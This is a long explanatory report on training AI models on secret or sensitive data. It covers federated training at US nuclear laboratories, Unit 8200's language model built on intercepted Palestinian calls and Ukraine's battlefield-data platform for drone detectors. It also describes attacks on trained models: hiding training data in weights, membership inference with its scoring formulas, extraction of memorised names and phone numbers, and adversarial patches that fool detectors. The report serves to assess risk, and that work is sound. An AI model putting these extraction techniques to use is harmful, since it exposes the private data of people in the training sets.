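*A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes going further by using the laboratory's experimental data, "including unique weapons testing data", to build "frontier-class AI models". It argues for sustained investment, which it says would make the models possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, expects two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to be in full use in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other is for less secret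 science, some of which lost its computer when Venado moved to a classified network.

### Sharing a model instead of the documents

The nuclear laboratories have already tried training a model together because each has data that it can't easily give to the others. This limits retrieval, since a system at Los Alamos can't quote a Sandia document that Los Alamos isn't allowed to hold. The project aims to "share the model without sharing the data" (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*).

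The three laboratories use federated training. Each starts with the same weights and trains its copy of the model on its own documents. Software then collects the three sets of weights and averages them. If a weight is 0.30 in one laboratory, 0.33 in another and 0.36 in the third, a simple average makes it 0.33. All three laboratories receive the averaged model and begin the next round. They signed a memorandum of understanding that allows the weights to leave their buildings, but the documents never do.

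The team tested whether this works as well as training in one place, using about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers split three ways. According to Carlson, a model with 8 billion weights took 45 hours to train on all the papers at one site and 28 hours with the three sites working together. A model with 70 billion weights took 38 hours at one site, on a larger set of chips, and the federated version was still unfinished in August 2026. The team also has real data from the laboratories, including an initial set of about 150 million tokens at Sandia. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* calls the prototype Chandler. Neither source says that the pilot used classified documents. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funded the pilot, has said that the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our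 classified datasets".

The plan makes sense only if the shared model picks up general knowledge from Sandia's files, such as how a certain alloy tends to fail, without the details that led Sandia to withhold the files. The laboratories haven't yet shown this. If Los Alamos staff may not read a Sandia report but can learn its contents from the model, the laboratories have in effect shared the report. Federated training controls where the documents are during training but doesn't limit what the finished model repeats. Sandia Lab News says that research will continue into making sure the model does not "memorize or replicate" the data, so the team is aware of the problem. A retrieval system could provide part of the same benefit if Sandia searched its own files on request and released approved passages. That would be slower, but somebody at Sandia would see each passage before it left.

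### Facts and skills

For facts, retrieval has most of the advantages over training. Suppose the number of ships in the Gulf changes between Monday and Thursday. A retrieval system can give the new count once someone adds Thursday's report to its library. An agency could also train its model on the new report, perhaps in a few minutes, but Monday's count would already have influenced the weights, so the model might give either number. The analyst would have no report to check the answer against.

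Training is especially unsuitable for a fact that appears in only one report. A model trained on that report and thousands of others might recall the fact too unreliably for an analyst to depend on it, but well enough for a persistent questioner to extract it. The agency would then have the risk of keeping the secret in the weights and little of the benefit. Experiments are needed to establish how often this happens.

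The case for training is stronger when the useful information is spread over a whole archive. Retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so an analyst who asks why the ships left will probably not get a report about a dockyard strike that doesn't mention ships. A model that searches repeatedly, using what it finds to choose its next search, will do better, but it still reads only a small part of the archive. A pattern that is faint across a thousand nuclear tests may not appear in any single passage. For numerical data like that, though, a specialised scientific model may be more useful than a chatbot, and far fewer people would need access to it.

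Skills are a stronger argument for training, and evidence from military models suggests that an agency can teach a model a lot without using secrets. The company behind *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) took gpt-oss-20b, a publicly released OpenAI model with roughly 20 billion weights, and trained it further on unclassified military material. The resulting model matched GPT-5, then widely regarded as one of the best models in the world, on a range of military tasks. The paper's examples of where a small specialised model can match or beat a large one include battlefield medicine, combat arms, vehicle maintenance and drawing up plans. The paper says the small model might do worse at other tasks, such as imitating Elizabethan prose. A model of this size can run on a device in the field, with no connection to a data centre.

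The company sells the system, so it had an interest in the result. It also compared a small trained model with a large general one, and left out the alternative that matters most here, which is the original gpt-oss-20b with access to the same manuals. A fuller test would give the same questions to four versions of one model: the original, the original with documents, the trained model, and the trained model with documents. It would score factual questions separately from tasks that need judgement.

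EdgeRunner's own product combines a trained model with a retrieval system, both running on the user's device. The model can learn how soldiers write and work from open material, then look up the details of the job at hand. An agency could do the same by training a model on public manuals and keeping the secrets in a library with access permissions. Training on more documents may not be the best way to teach a model a skill anyway. Carlson reports that the laboratories' model improved when the team added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, another model grades them and training favours the better ones. Reinforcement learning also cost much more than continued training on the documents.

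Reading classified files does not give a model skills for which the only good examples are secret, such as interpreting images from a classified satellite. Documents also cannot teach it to understand a spoken dialect that people rarely write down, and an intelligence agency's only large supply of examples may be its recordings of private phone calls.

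## Israel's Unit 8200 and the model trained on intercepted calls

In 2024, Unit 8200, the arm of Israeli military intelligence that intercepts communications, was training a language model on its enormous supply of recorded calls. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call revealed the details in March 2025 after a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* relies on three unnamed Israeli security sources and a little-noticed lecture given at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024 by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's lead.

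This is the best-documented case of an agency training a language model directly on its own intelligence, but the investigation does not give the model's size or any test results. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, which the unit obtained partly through its surveillance of Palestinians, but nobody has explained where the rest came from.

### Why the unit wanted ordinary phone calls

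The army set up a team to explore military uses of generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sayedoff recalled, with some irony, the early hope that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be". The unit asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, but OpenAI refused and would not let the unit build the model into its internal, offline system. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025), the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

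Sayedoff said the existing models could process only standard Arabic, the form used in writing and broadcasting. Arabic speakers talk to each other in dialects, which have different vocabulary and grammar. "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd?* in a textbook and *shū biddak?* on the phone in Ramallah. Newspapers and books contain little dialect, so a model trained mostly on them gives dialect words a low probability and may misinterpret them. Sayedoff said the unit concentrated on "the dialects that hate us". The Jerusalem Post reported that these included Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic, and that the unit also taught the model military terms used by armed groups.

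Engineers could not simply download more text in Arabic dialects, because people speak the dialects far more than they publish in them. *DiaSet*, by Israeli, Naaman and colleagues, describes a public collection of Palestinian Arabic, transcribed by hand from YouTube interviews and from conversations acted out by volunteers. *On ChatGPT and Large Language Models*, by Jarrar at Birzeit University in the West Bank, lists collections that cover six dialects and contain 1.4 million tokens in all. Unit 8200's reported total is roughly 70,000 times larger, though the comparison is loose because the Birzeit researchers also labelled their text, which is slow work.

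Dull calls are as useful as important ones for training a model. One security source gave the example of somebody phoning to say that they are waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore that call, but the source described it as "gold" for training.

At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a three-minute call contains 450 words, so 100 billion words would fill about 220 million calls. The investigation mentions "millions" of conversations. Either the unit used far more calls than "millions" suggests, or much of the text came from elsewhere, such as intercepted messages or ordinary written Arabic.

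Even 100 billion words is too little to train a modern language model from scratch. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*, estimate that this takes tens to hundreds of trillions of words. They describe a successful Hebrew model, DictaLM 2.0, whose developers further trained an existing model on about 50 billion words of Hebrew. Unit 8200 probably also adapted an existing model, one whose weights anyone can download, though the investigation does not confirm this. If so, its method resembles the Pentagon's plan to continue training a finished model on secret data.

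Dialect is a weaker reason to train on secret data now than it was in 2022. In August 2026, researchers in Abu Dhabi announced a test of how well models handle Arab culture in 13 national dialects. The National (2026) reported a "striking gap" in studies so far between how well many models understand everyday Arabic and how well they speak it. An intelligence service mostly needs a model to understand it. Phone calls are still harder than typed text, because people mumble, interrupt each other and use private slang. But an agency starting today should first test an ordinary commercial model on its transcripts, because it might need much less secret training data, or none.

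### Did the model learn about people, or look them up?

The unit wanted a model that could do more than translate. It already had smaller models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and searched them for keywords. According to +972's sources, one of them picked out Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking", and the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose people to arrest.

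The large model was supposed to answer questions about individuals. Ori Goshen, who runs the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said an officer might ask such a system whether two people had ever met or whether someone had ever committed a particular act. He confirmed that some of the company's employees had worked on the project as reservists.

The model could learn about people during training and answer from its weights, or it could learn only the dialect from the calls and search the unit's files for each question, as the American retrieval systems do. The published accounts do not make clear which design the unit chose. Goshen emphasised the ability to retrieve data scattered across many sources, which sounds like the second design, but he was talking about the benefits of language models to intelligence agencies in general. Sayedoff spoke of collecting "all the data the State of Israel has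 ever had in Arabic", which describes the training set and would fit either design.

As with the count of warships in the Gulf, retrieval would almost certainly have to supply many of the facts, because the training data would not include later meetings and the model may not reliably recall a single call. Goshen warned that these models often produce answers that make no sense. If the software retrieved the original call, an officer could at least check the answer by listening to it.

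But the weights may hold personal facts even if the model uses retrieval to answer questions. If the unit used full transcripts to teach the model the dialect, it also trained the model on the names, addresses and illnesses in them. It would take experiments to find out how much of this a user could recover. The unit could have replaced the names with invented ones first, with little effect on what the model learned about the dialect, but none of the sources mentions whether it did.

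### People suspected of nothing

A leak from this model could hurt the people on the calls, most of whom have no connection to any secret, whereas in the American examples it would mainly hurt the government and its informants. The call about the school has no intelligence value, but a stranger could learn from it where a particular child will be and when. More than a decade ago, former soldiers of Unit 8200 testified that they had monitored civilians to find material for blackmail, including debts, serious illnesses and sexual orientation. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal who obtained the training set could also use it for blackmail, as could a dishonest officer.

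According to The Jerusalem Post, the unit had to gather its Arabic text in one place before it could train the model. This created a security risk before training began, because calls that had been spread over many systems, perhaps with different people able to open each one, became a single collection that engineers needed to work with. Officers may also guard such a collection according to its intelligence value, though this is inference. They would protect a militant commander's calls carefully and treat the family calls as bulk training material, although those calls concern far more people.

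Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, objects that the unit took highly personal information from people under no suspicion and trained a tool on it that could later help to create suspicion. He also calls language models "guessing machines" whose guesses could incriminate people. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, considers the whole enterprise a grave and continuous violation of Palestinians' rights. He says Israel uses them as laboratory subjects for technology that helps to maintain the occupation.

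The army would not answer detailed questions. It told +972 and its partners that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure "maximum accuracy of the intelligence information", and it told The Jerusalem Post that it uses a variety of methods to detect and suppress terrorist activity. These statements address Campbell's worry about errors in general terms, but not the objection about where the data came from. Some of +972's intelligence sources were more concerned about the number of arrests in the West Bank than about accuracy. A vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian there without charge or trial for six months, renewably, so even a model that made no mistakes would lead to more people being imprisoned.

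Surveillance on this scale may also make the data less reliable, because Palestinians who know the army is listening may say things they want it to hear.

### Engineers who go back to work

The project made little progress until the war in Gaza began in October 2023 and the army called up reservists, among them language model specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said the specialists brought knowledge that very few companies had. The Week (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that reservists from these companies and Unit 8200 had set up a project called "The Studio" to apply their expertise to military AI. Google said its employees' reserve duty "is not connected to Google". Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to +972.

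A reservist who spends six months on the model and then returns to an engineering job in Tel Aviv or California can be a security risk without taking any files. She may remember which phone networks the unit can intercept, how it cleans its transcripts and which slang the model still gets wrong. Knowing that slang would help anyone trying to avoid detection. The reports contain no allegation that a reservist has leaked anything, and the risk is an inference from who did the work. But outsiders did learn about the model because people talked about it, one of them at a public conference.

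The companies' secrets are also at risk. If the specialists brought techniques that only a few firms knew, some of what their employers spent heavily to learn may now be in a military system. People other than reservists also move between the unit and industry. Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) notes that technology companies recruit so many of the unit's graduates that people speak of an "8200-to-tech pipeline". By February 2026, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 during the October 2023 attack, had registered an AI company that is seeking government business, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF*.

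In June 2026 Microsoft promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States, so that staff understand how to handle the requirements (The National, 2026). A clearance can put an employee in conflict with her company, because a government may forbid her to tell her employer about work that breaks its rules. The Pentagon's plan would create a milder version of this conflict, because cleared engineers would move between a classified training run and their company's ordinary projects.

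### The archive on Microsoft's servers

In August 2025 the same three news organisations reported that Unit 8200 had been storing its intercepts on Azure since 2022. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) summarises their findings that the archive held recordings of millions of Palestinian mobile phone calls a day, and that officers used it to choose bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people. At the rate given in the headline, "a million calls an hour", the unit could collect 220 million calls in about nine days, so the reported size of the training set is at least plausible. However, the March investigation does not mention the archive, and it is unclear whether the model was trained on the same recordings.

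In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms of service. After the Guardian's August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president announced that it had disabled some of the defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025) explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

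To respect the customer's privacy, the investigators never opened the files and worked instead from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirms that they kept to this until the inquiry ended. The Decoder criticised the final report in 2026 for not examining the contents of the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined 7amleh, Amnesty International and others in asking for the full findings. It complained that Microsoft still had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. Without access to a customer's files, a host can't tell whether the customer is using them to train a model.

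Microsoft was able to cut off the storage because it ran the servers. It could not have cut off a trained model on the unit's own offline computers, and it acknowledges that it can't see how customers use its software on such machines. If the unit did train a model on calls from the archive, the weights would have retained whatever the model had learned from them even after Microsoft cut off the storage.

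The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. According to a document in the case, Israeli authorities have been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked access, even though Unit 8200 had reportedly made extra backups before the cut-off. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and the report mentions no ruling. He can challenge specific recordings, but a person detained because of an answer a model generated from its weights might have none to challenge, and the officer who asked the question might not know whether a recording ever existed.

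## Ukraine's platform for training allied models on combat data

Ukraine lets outside companies train their models on its combat footage but does not let them take the footage away. As in the Pentagon's plan, companies bring their models to the data. But many of the models trained on Ukraine's platform then have to leave it, because their developers want to put them on drones.

The arrangement began with the Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine's digital ministry announced on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). Palantir provided the software for the Dataroom, which is named after Brave1, the government's programme for defence start-ups. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) reports that it opened with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones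 that Russia sends in large numbers. At first, only Ukrainian developers who had passed a security check could use it.

On 12 March, the government's Resolution No. 310 allowed both companies and allied countries to train models on the defence ministry's data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)). The training platform is called Avengers Labs. The team that runs it also built DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, which supplies most of the images.

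Germany announced a partnership with Ukraine in April, and Britain signed one on 24 August. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Britain as the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs itself. By late November, Denmark was also involved and Ukraine's defence ministry was merging Avengers Labs with the Brave1 Dataroom, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. By then, more than 130 companies had used the Dataroom to develop over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets.

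### Teaching a drone to recognise a tank

Avengers Labs holds about 5 million annotated frames, which are video stills in which objects such as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones are marked and named. A company can use the frames to train a detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.91".

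The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes two common uses. In one, a human operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target on its own and acts according to its mission. The ministry's own detector, trained on the same frames, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets. The 70% is hard to judge because the ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged objects indiscriminately would also find many targets.

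Companies do not need the whole collection. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and none of tanks or trenches. CEPA reports that each company will get data suited to its task while the state keeps control of the full database. Limiting each company's data also improves security, because a model can't leak frames it never trained on.

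### From application to battlefield

A Ukrainian company applies by letter to the defence ministry, which has 30 days to review the application. The company must show that its owners and managers have no ties to Russia and that it is not under sanctions. It then signs an agreement that covers, among other things, where and for how long it may use the platform, what it must keep confidential and how the ministry will monitor it. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, according to Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary of the resolution. British companies go through their own defence ministry, which planned to choose up to 12 in a competition this autumn. Ukraine then runs an export-control check before admitting them (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs*).

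The company's model then goes into what the ministry calls a secure perimeter. The company can train and test it there but can't download the frames, and the resolution forbids direct access that would let anyone extract or copy them. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays releasing the data, so that nobody can use it to find soldiers who are still fighting. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports the same restrictions for the British companies.

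None of the official announcements states plainly that companies may take the trained weights away, but some companies almost certainly do. By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three of the resulting products were in use on the battlefield. When Russian jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone can't reach a model in Kyiv, so the model's weights have to be on board. The British competition calls for models that work under these conditions, with little contact with people or navigation satellites. A British company is also about to install a security system that uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors at a defence site in Britain. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the system as a combination of Ukrainian data and British technology, but doesn't make clear whether it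 was trained on Avengers Labs.

Ownership of the trained weights is not public. The resolution treats AI models developed in the project as military goods, and a company's permission to use the ministry's software is non-exclusive, but neither fact establishes who owns the weights. A government policy from April urges the parties to defence projects to specify in their contracts who owns the results, but the ministry has not published its contracts with the companies on Avengers Labs. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* points out that public releases about the Dataroom also do not specify the data rights in the agreement with Palantir.

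The only known check on a model leaving Ukraine is legal. The defence ministry may export military goods from the project if the State Export Control Service authorises it. It is unclear whether a British company needs the same authorisation to take home a model it brought to Ukraine. The ministry has not described any technical test of how much an outgoing model reveals about the frames.

Yulia Svyrydenko, the prime minister, said companies could train models without direct access to sensitive databases (Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026)). That is credible because the platform's operators can enforce it with ordinary access controls. Fedorov went further, saying companies could train models without Ukraine giving away sensitive data, and Компьютерное Обозрение wrote in November that keeping the data inside lets foreign developers take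 part with no risk of a leak. A ban on downloads can't guarantee that because the developer gets the weights, which is also the problem with the American nuclear laboratories' shared model.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov considered a supplier who provides the training code, never sees the data and later receives the finished model. They wrote code that hid training data in the weights of image and text models while leaving the models about as accurate as before. One method overwrites the last few binary digits of each weight, which hardly affect the output. If it used the lowest byte of each four-byte weight, a detector with 25 million weights could hold 25 megabytes of hidden data, enough for 500 photographs of 50 kilobytes each. Rounding the weights before release would destroy these copies,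 but the paper includes other methods that don't rely on the last digits. Ukraine could reduce the risk much further by running only training code that its own engineers had written or inspected. The public rules don't cover whose code runs inside the perimeter.

### What a departing model could reveal

An honest developer's model also reveals some information. Its list of labels shows which targets it can recognise. Its input format shows roughly which sensor it works with, since a model for thermal images of a certain size was probably built for a certain class of camera. Russia would learn little from most of this because it already knows, for example, that Ukraine is looking for its tanks.

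An enemy that obtained the model's weights could learn from its mistakes. Drones often crash in enemy territory, and some will be intact enough for an engineer to copy the weights unless the developer has protected them. The engineer could then photograph a tank under different nets and cages and see which ones lower the score. A quicker method is to use the calculation that shows training software how to change the weights to reduce the error, because it can also show an attacker how to change the image to increase the error. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used this method in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) to design a printed picture about the size of a sheet of paper. When a person held it in front of their body, a widely used detector often failed to find them.

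An attacker can sometimes also work out whether a developer trained a model on a particular image. This is called membership inference, and it works because models tend to be more confident about images from their training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini and colleagues trained many image classifiers, some with a given picture in the training data and some without it, and recorded how confident each one was about the picture. They then took the confidence *s* of the model under attack and calculated

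Λ = *p*(*s* | picture in the training data) / *p*(*s* | picture not in the training data)

A high ratio suggests that the picture was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the method identified about 8% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and fewer pictures of each, it identified about 28%.

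Russia would need to have the picture already to carry out this attack. If it had intercepted a frame from a Ukrainian drone's video, it might be able to confirm that the frame was in the training set, which would be mildly useful at best. The percentages might also be quite different for a detector trained on millions of frames, many of them nearly identical because they come from the same video.

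Recovering an unknown picture would be more serious, and researchers have done it under favourable conditions. Haim, Vardi and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), recovered recognisable photographs from the weights alone, but they used small, simple networks trained on a few hundred images. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) recovered a recognisable face from a face recognition model, given only the person's name and the model's confidence scores. This worked because each label in the model belonged to one person. The label "Shahed" covers thousands of pictures, so the same method would probably produce a blurry picture of a drone that Russia builds itself.

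A language model trained on the Port Velm report might answer a question with the words "harbour pilot", but a detector outputs only boxes, scores and labels from a fixed list, none of which can name a village or a unit. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that training footage could contain highly sensitive information about areas of operation, tactics and targeting. Much of that information is in the background of the frames or the order of events, which a detector doesn't report. Theft of the footage itself would matter far more. The ministry hasn't explained what its anonymisation removes, but the coordinates that many drones display over their video would be an obvious thing to remove first.

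This reassurance applies to detectors, but not to every model a partner might want to train. A defence source told Janes that Britain is considering using the data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). A model that helps commanders decide what to attack might learn from records of what Ukrainian commanders attacked, and those records reveal tactics. If it were also a language model, it could describe the tactics to anyone who asked. Image generators are also riskier than detectors. Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than a thousand training images from such models, including photographs of individual people.

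### Why Ukraine takes the risk

Ukraine needs better drones quickly. Jamming and other countermeasures defeat a large share of drone missions. A drone that can find its own way to a target doesn't depend on a radio link. Private companies could hardly assemble a collection of combat data of this size and quality themselves. Walrus considers labelling and cleaning the data, along with training, the most expensive parts of the work. It also considers labelling and cleaning more important to the result than the model. The ministry labels and cleans the data once for everyone, so dozens of companies can try different designs and the ministry can use the good ones against Russia.

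The data also gives Ukraine something to bargain with. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that a country loses its leverage once it hands over its data. If partners have to come to Kyiv to train their models, they have to keep up the relationship, and a single centre in the ministry can change or withdraw their permission. Britain has offered Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies in exchange for access, but the declaration the two countries signed is not legally binding, according to hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet.

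Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest that a partner who walked away would lose both the data it had already trained on and any new data. If the weights have left the platform, though, the partner still has a working model. An agreement can set an end date for the model's use, but Ukraine would struggle to enforce that on a computer in another country. The partner could also use the model to label footage from its own drones, then train a successor on the labeled footage.

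Such a model would become less useful with time. Russian crews keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a modified tank. Ukraine's leverage therefore comes mostly from supplying new images, which is one reason it can let a model leave its control. The loss of usefulness also limits the damage if Russia captures a model, at least if developers retrain often enough to correct the weaknesses that the Russians find. An intelligence agency can't count on its secrets becoming less sensitive in the same way, because an informant's name can be just as dangerous after ten years.

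Steckler and Winter-Levy acknowledge other limits. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, though mostly from overhead surveillance and wars against weaker opponents, and synthetic data is improving. Ukraine also depends too heavily on its allies to make a credible threat to cut them off, and if it made access too difficult, they might invest in alternatives.

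## Experiments that recover training data from fine-tuned models

Researchers have trained language models on emails, hospital records and news articles and then tried to get the texts back out. Their success rates range from almost zero to more than 90%. Most of the variation comes from how much the attacker already knew, how the researchers trained the model and what they counted as success. All of these experiments used unclassified data, so an agency has to work out which most resembles its own files and users.

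### What an attacker can try

A model has memorized a passage verbatim when its weights encode that particular passage, so that it gives the exact wording a much higher probability than general knowledge of the language would explain. Researchers usually test for this by extraction, which means getting the model to write the passage out. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common procedure. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the other 50, called the suffix. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

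*p*(suffix | prefix) = *p*(*t*₅₁ | *t*₁…*t*₅₀) × *p*(*t*₅₂ | *t*₁…*t*₅₁) × … × *p*(*t*₁₀₀ | *t*₁…*t*₉₉)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A model therefore reproduces long passages reliably only if it has memorized them very well. A name or a date is just a few tokens long, so it can come out even when the model has memorized it less well.

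This attacker must already have the exact prefix. An attacker without it can have the model generate large amounts of text without a prompt, then try to identify any passages that come from the training data.

Membership inference, which the last section described for drone footage, only tests whether a text was in the training data, so the attacker must already have the complete text. The attacker usually also needs the probabilities the model gives each token, which many chat interfaces don't show, and the best methods require the base model from before fine-tuning as well. Confirming that a text was in the training data can still be valuable. Suppose Port Velm's security service suspects three harbour pilots of informing and tells each one a different date for the next shipment. If it learned which date was in the American training set, it would know which pilot to arrest. To do this,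 it would need someone with access to the model and a good guess at the report's wording.

### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) built a training set from the emails of the energy company Enron. It combined 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 target emails, each containing a phone number. Half of the targets appeared once in the training set. The rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 emails in each of these four groups.

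The researchers trained adapters for two small models, one with about 1 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. They then gave each model the text of an email up to the phone number and always took the most likely next token. An answer counted only if every digit was right.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
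| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The figures for a single copy may somewhat overstate the effect of fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data. Phone numbers within a company also often share their first digits, which leaves fewer digits to memorize. But neither factor explains the rise from one copy to five.

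An attacker would also get many wrong numbers and need to tell them from the right ones. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the probability the model assigns to a number is a good indicator of whether it is correct. The model gave a randomly chosen correct number a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. More elaborate scores did little or no better.

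Larger models may be more vulnerable to extraction. In a related test on pretraining data, the same researchers extracted 20% of the suffixes from a model with 125 million weights and 71% from one with 6 billion. Each passage had appeared only once in the data, although the test's creators had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. The models the Pentagon wants to train are probably much larger than either model tested.

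### Names the model never had to write

An agency might hope to avoid the problem by training a model to turn secret reports into summaries without names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar setup at a university hospital in Munich, using 26,306 German discharge summaries to train models to write follow-up plans for patients. People's names appeared in the records the models received but not in the plans they learned to produce. The researchers then gave the models the 50 tokens before a name and let them continue the text.

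Exact recovery was rare. The 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 produced one correct name after fine-tuning, the same number as before. When also given the name's first letter, it produced 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but the 91 included only 15 different names. Among other models given the first letter, a Qwen model rose from 15 correct answers to 47, while an 8-billion-weight Llama fell from 83 to 48.

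Szep and colleagues also used a looser count, which accepted any name that occurred anywhere in the records. On that count, a 3-billion-weight Llama produced 945 names before fine-tuning and 4,803 after. This result is harder to interpret because a model that can write German will often produce common German surnames even if it was never trained on the records, which is why the counts before fine-tuning were already high.

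The Enron attack probably did so much better because the models learned to write text that included the phone numbers. Every pass through the data directly increased the probability of the right digits. Training a model only on outputs without names therefore seems to help a lot, but the 91 correct answers are a reason to test such a model before giving it to people who aren't allowed to know the names.

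The two studies also appear to disagree about repetition, but they measured different kinds. In the hospital records, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The Enron researchers repeated whole emails, so the same prefix led to the same phone number each time. A doctor's name in hundreds of records follows hundreds of different prefixes, so the model doesn't form an especially strong link between any one prefix and the name. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. Names in the document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger.

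### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Training only an adapter usually causes less memorization than full fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared the two methods on BBC news articles, using 10,000 passages from the training set and 10,000 from outside it.

Their attack uses the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Training on a passage tends to raise the probability of the correct token even when that token does not become the model's top prediction. For each wrongly predicted token, the attacker calculates the change in the correct token's log probability, δ = ln *p*(fine-tuned) − ln *p*(base). The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases, and a high score suggests that the passage was in the training set. The following table gives the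 share of training passages that the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of passages outside the training set.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

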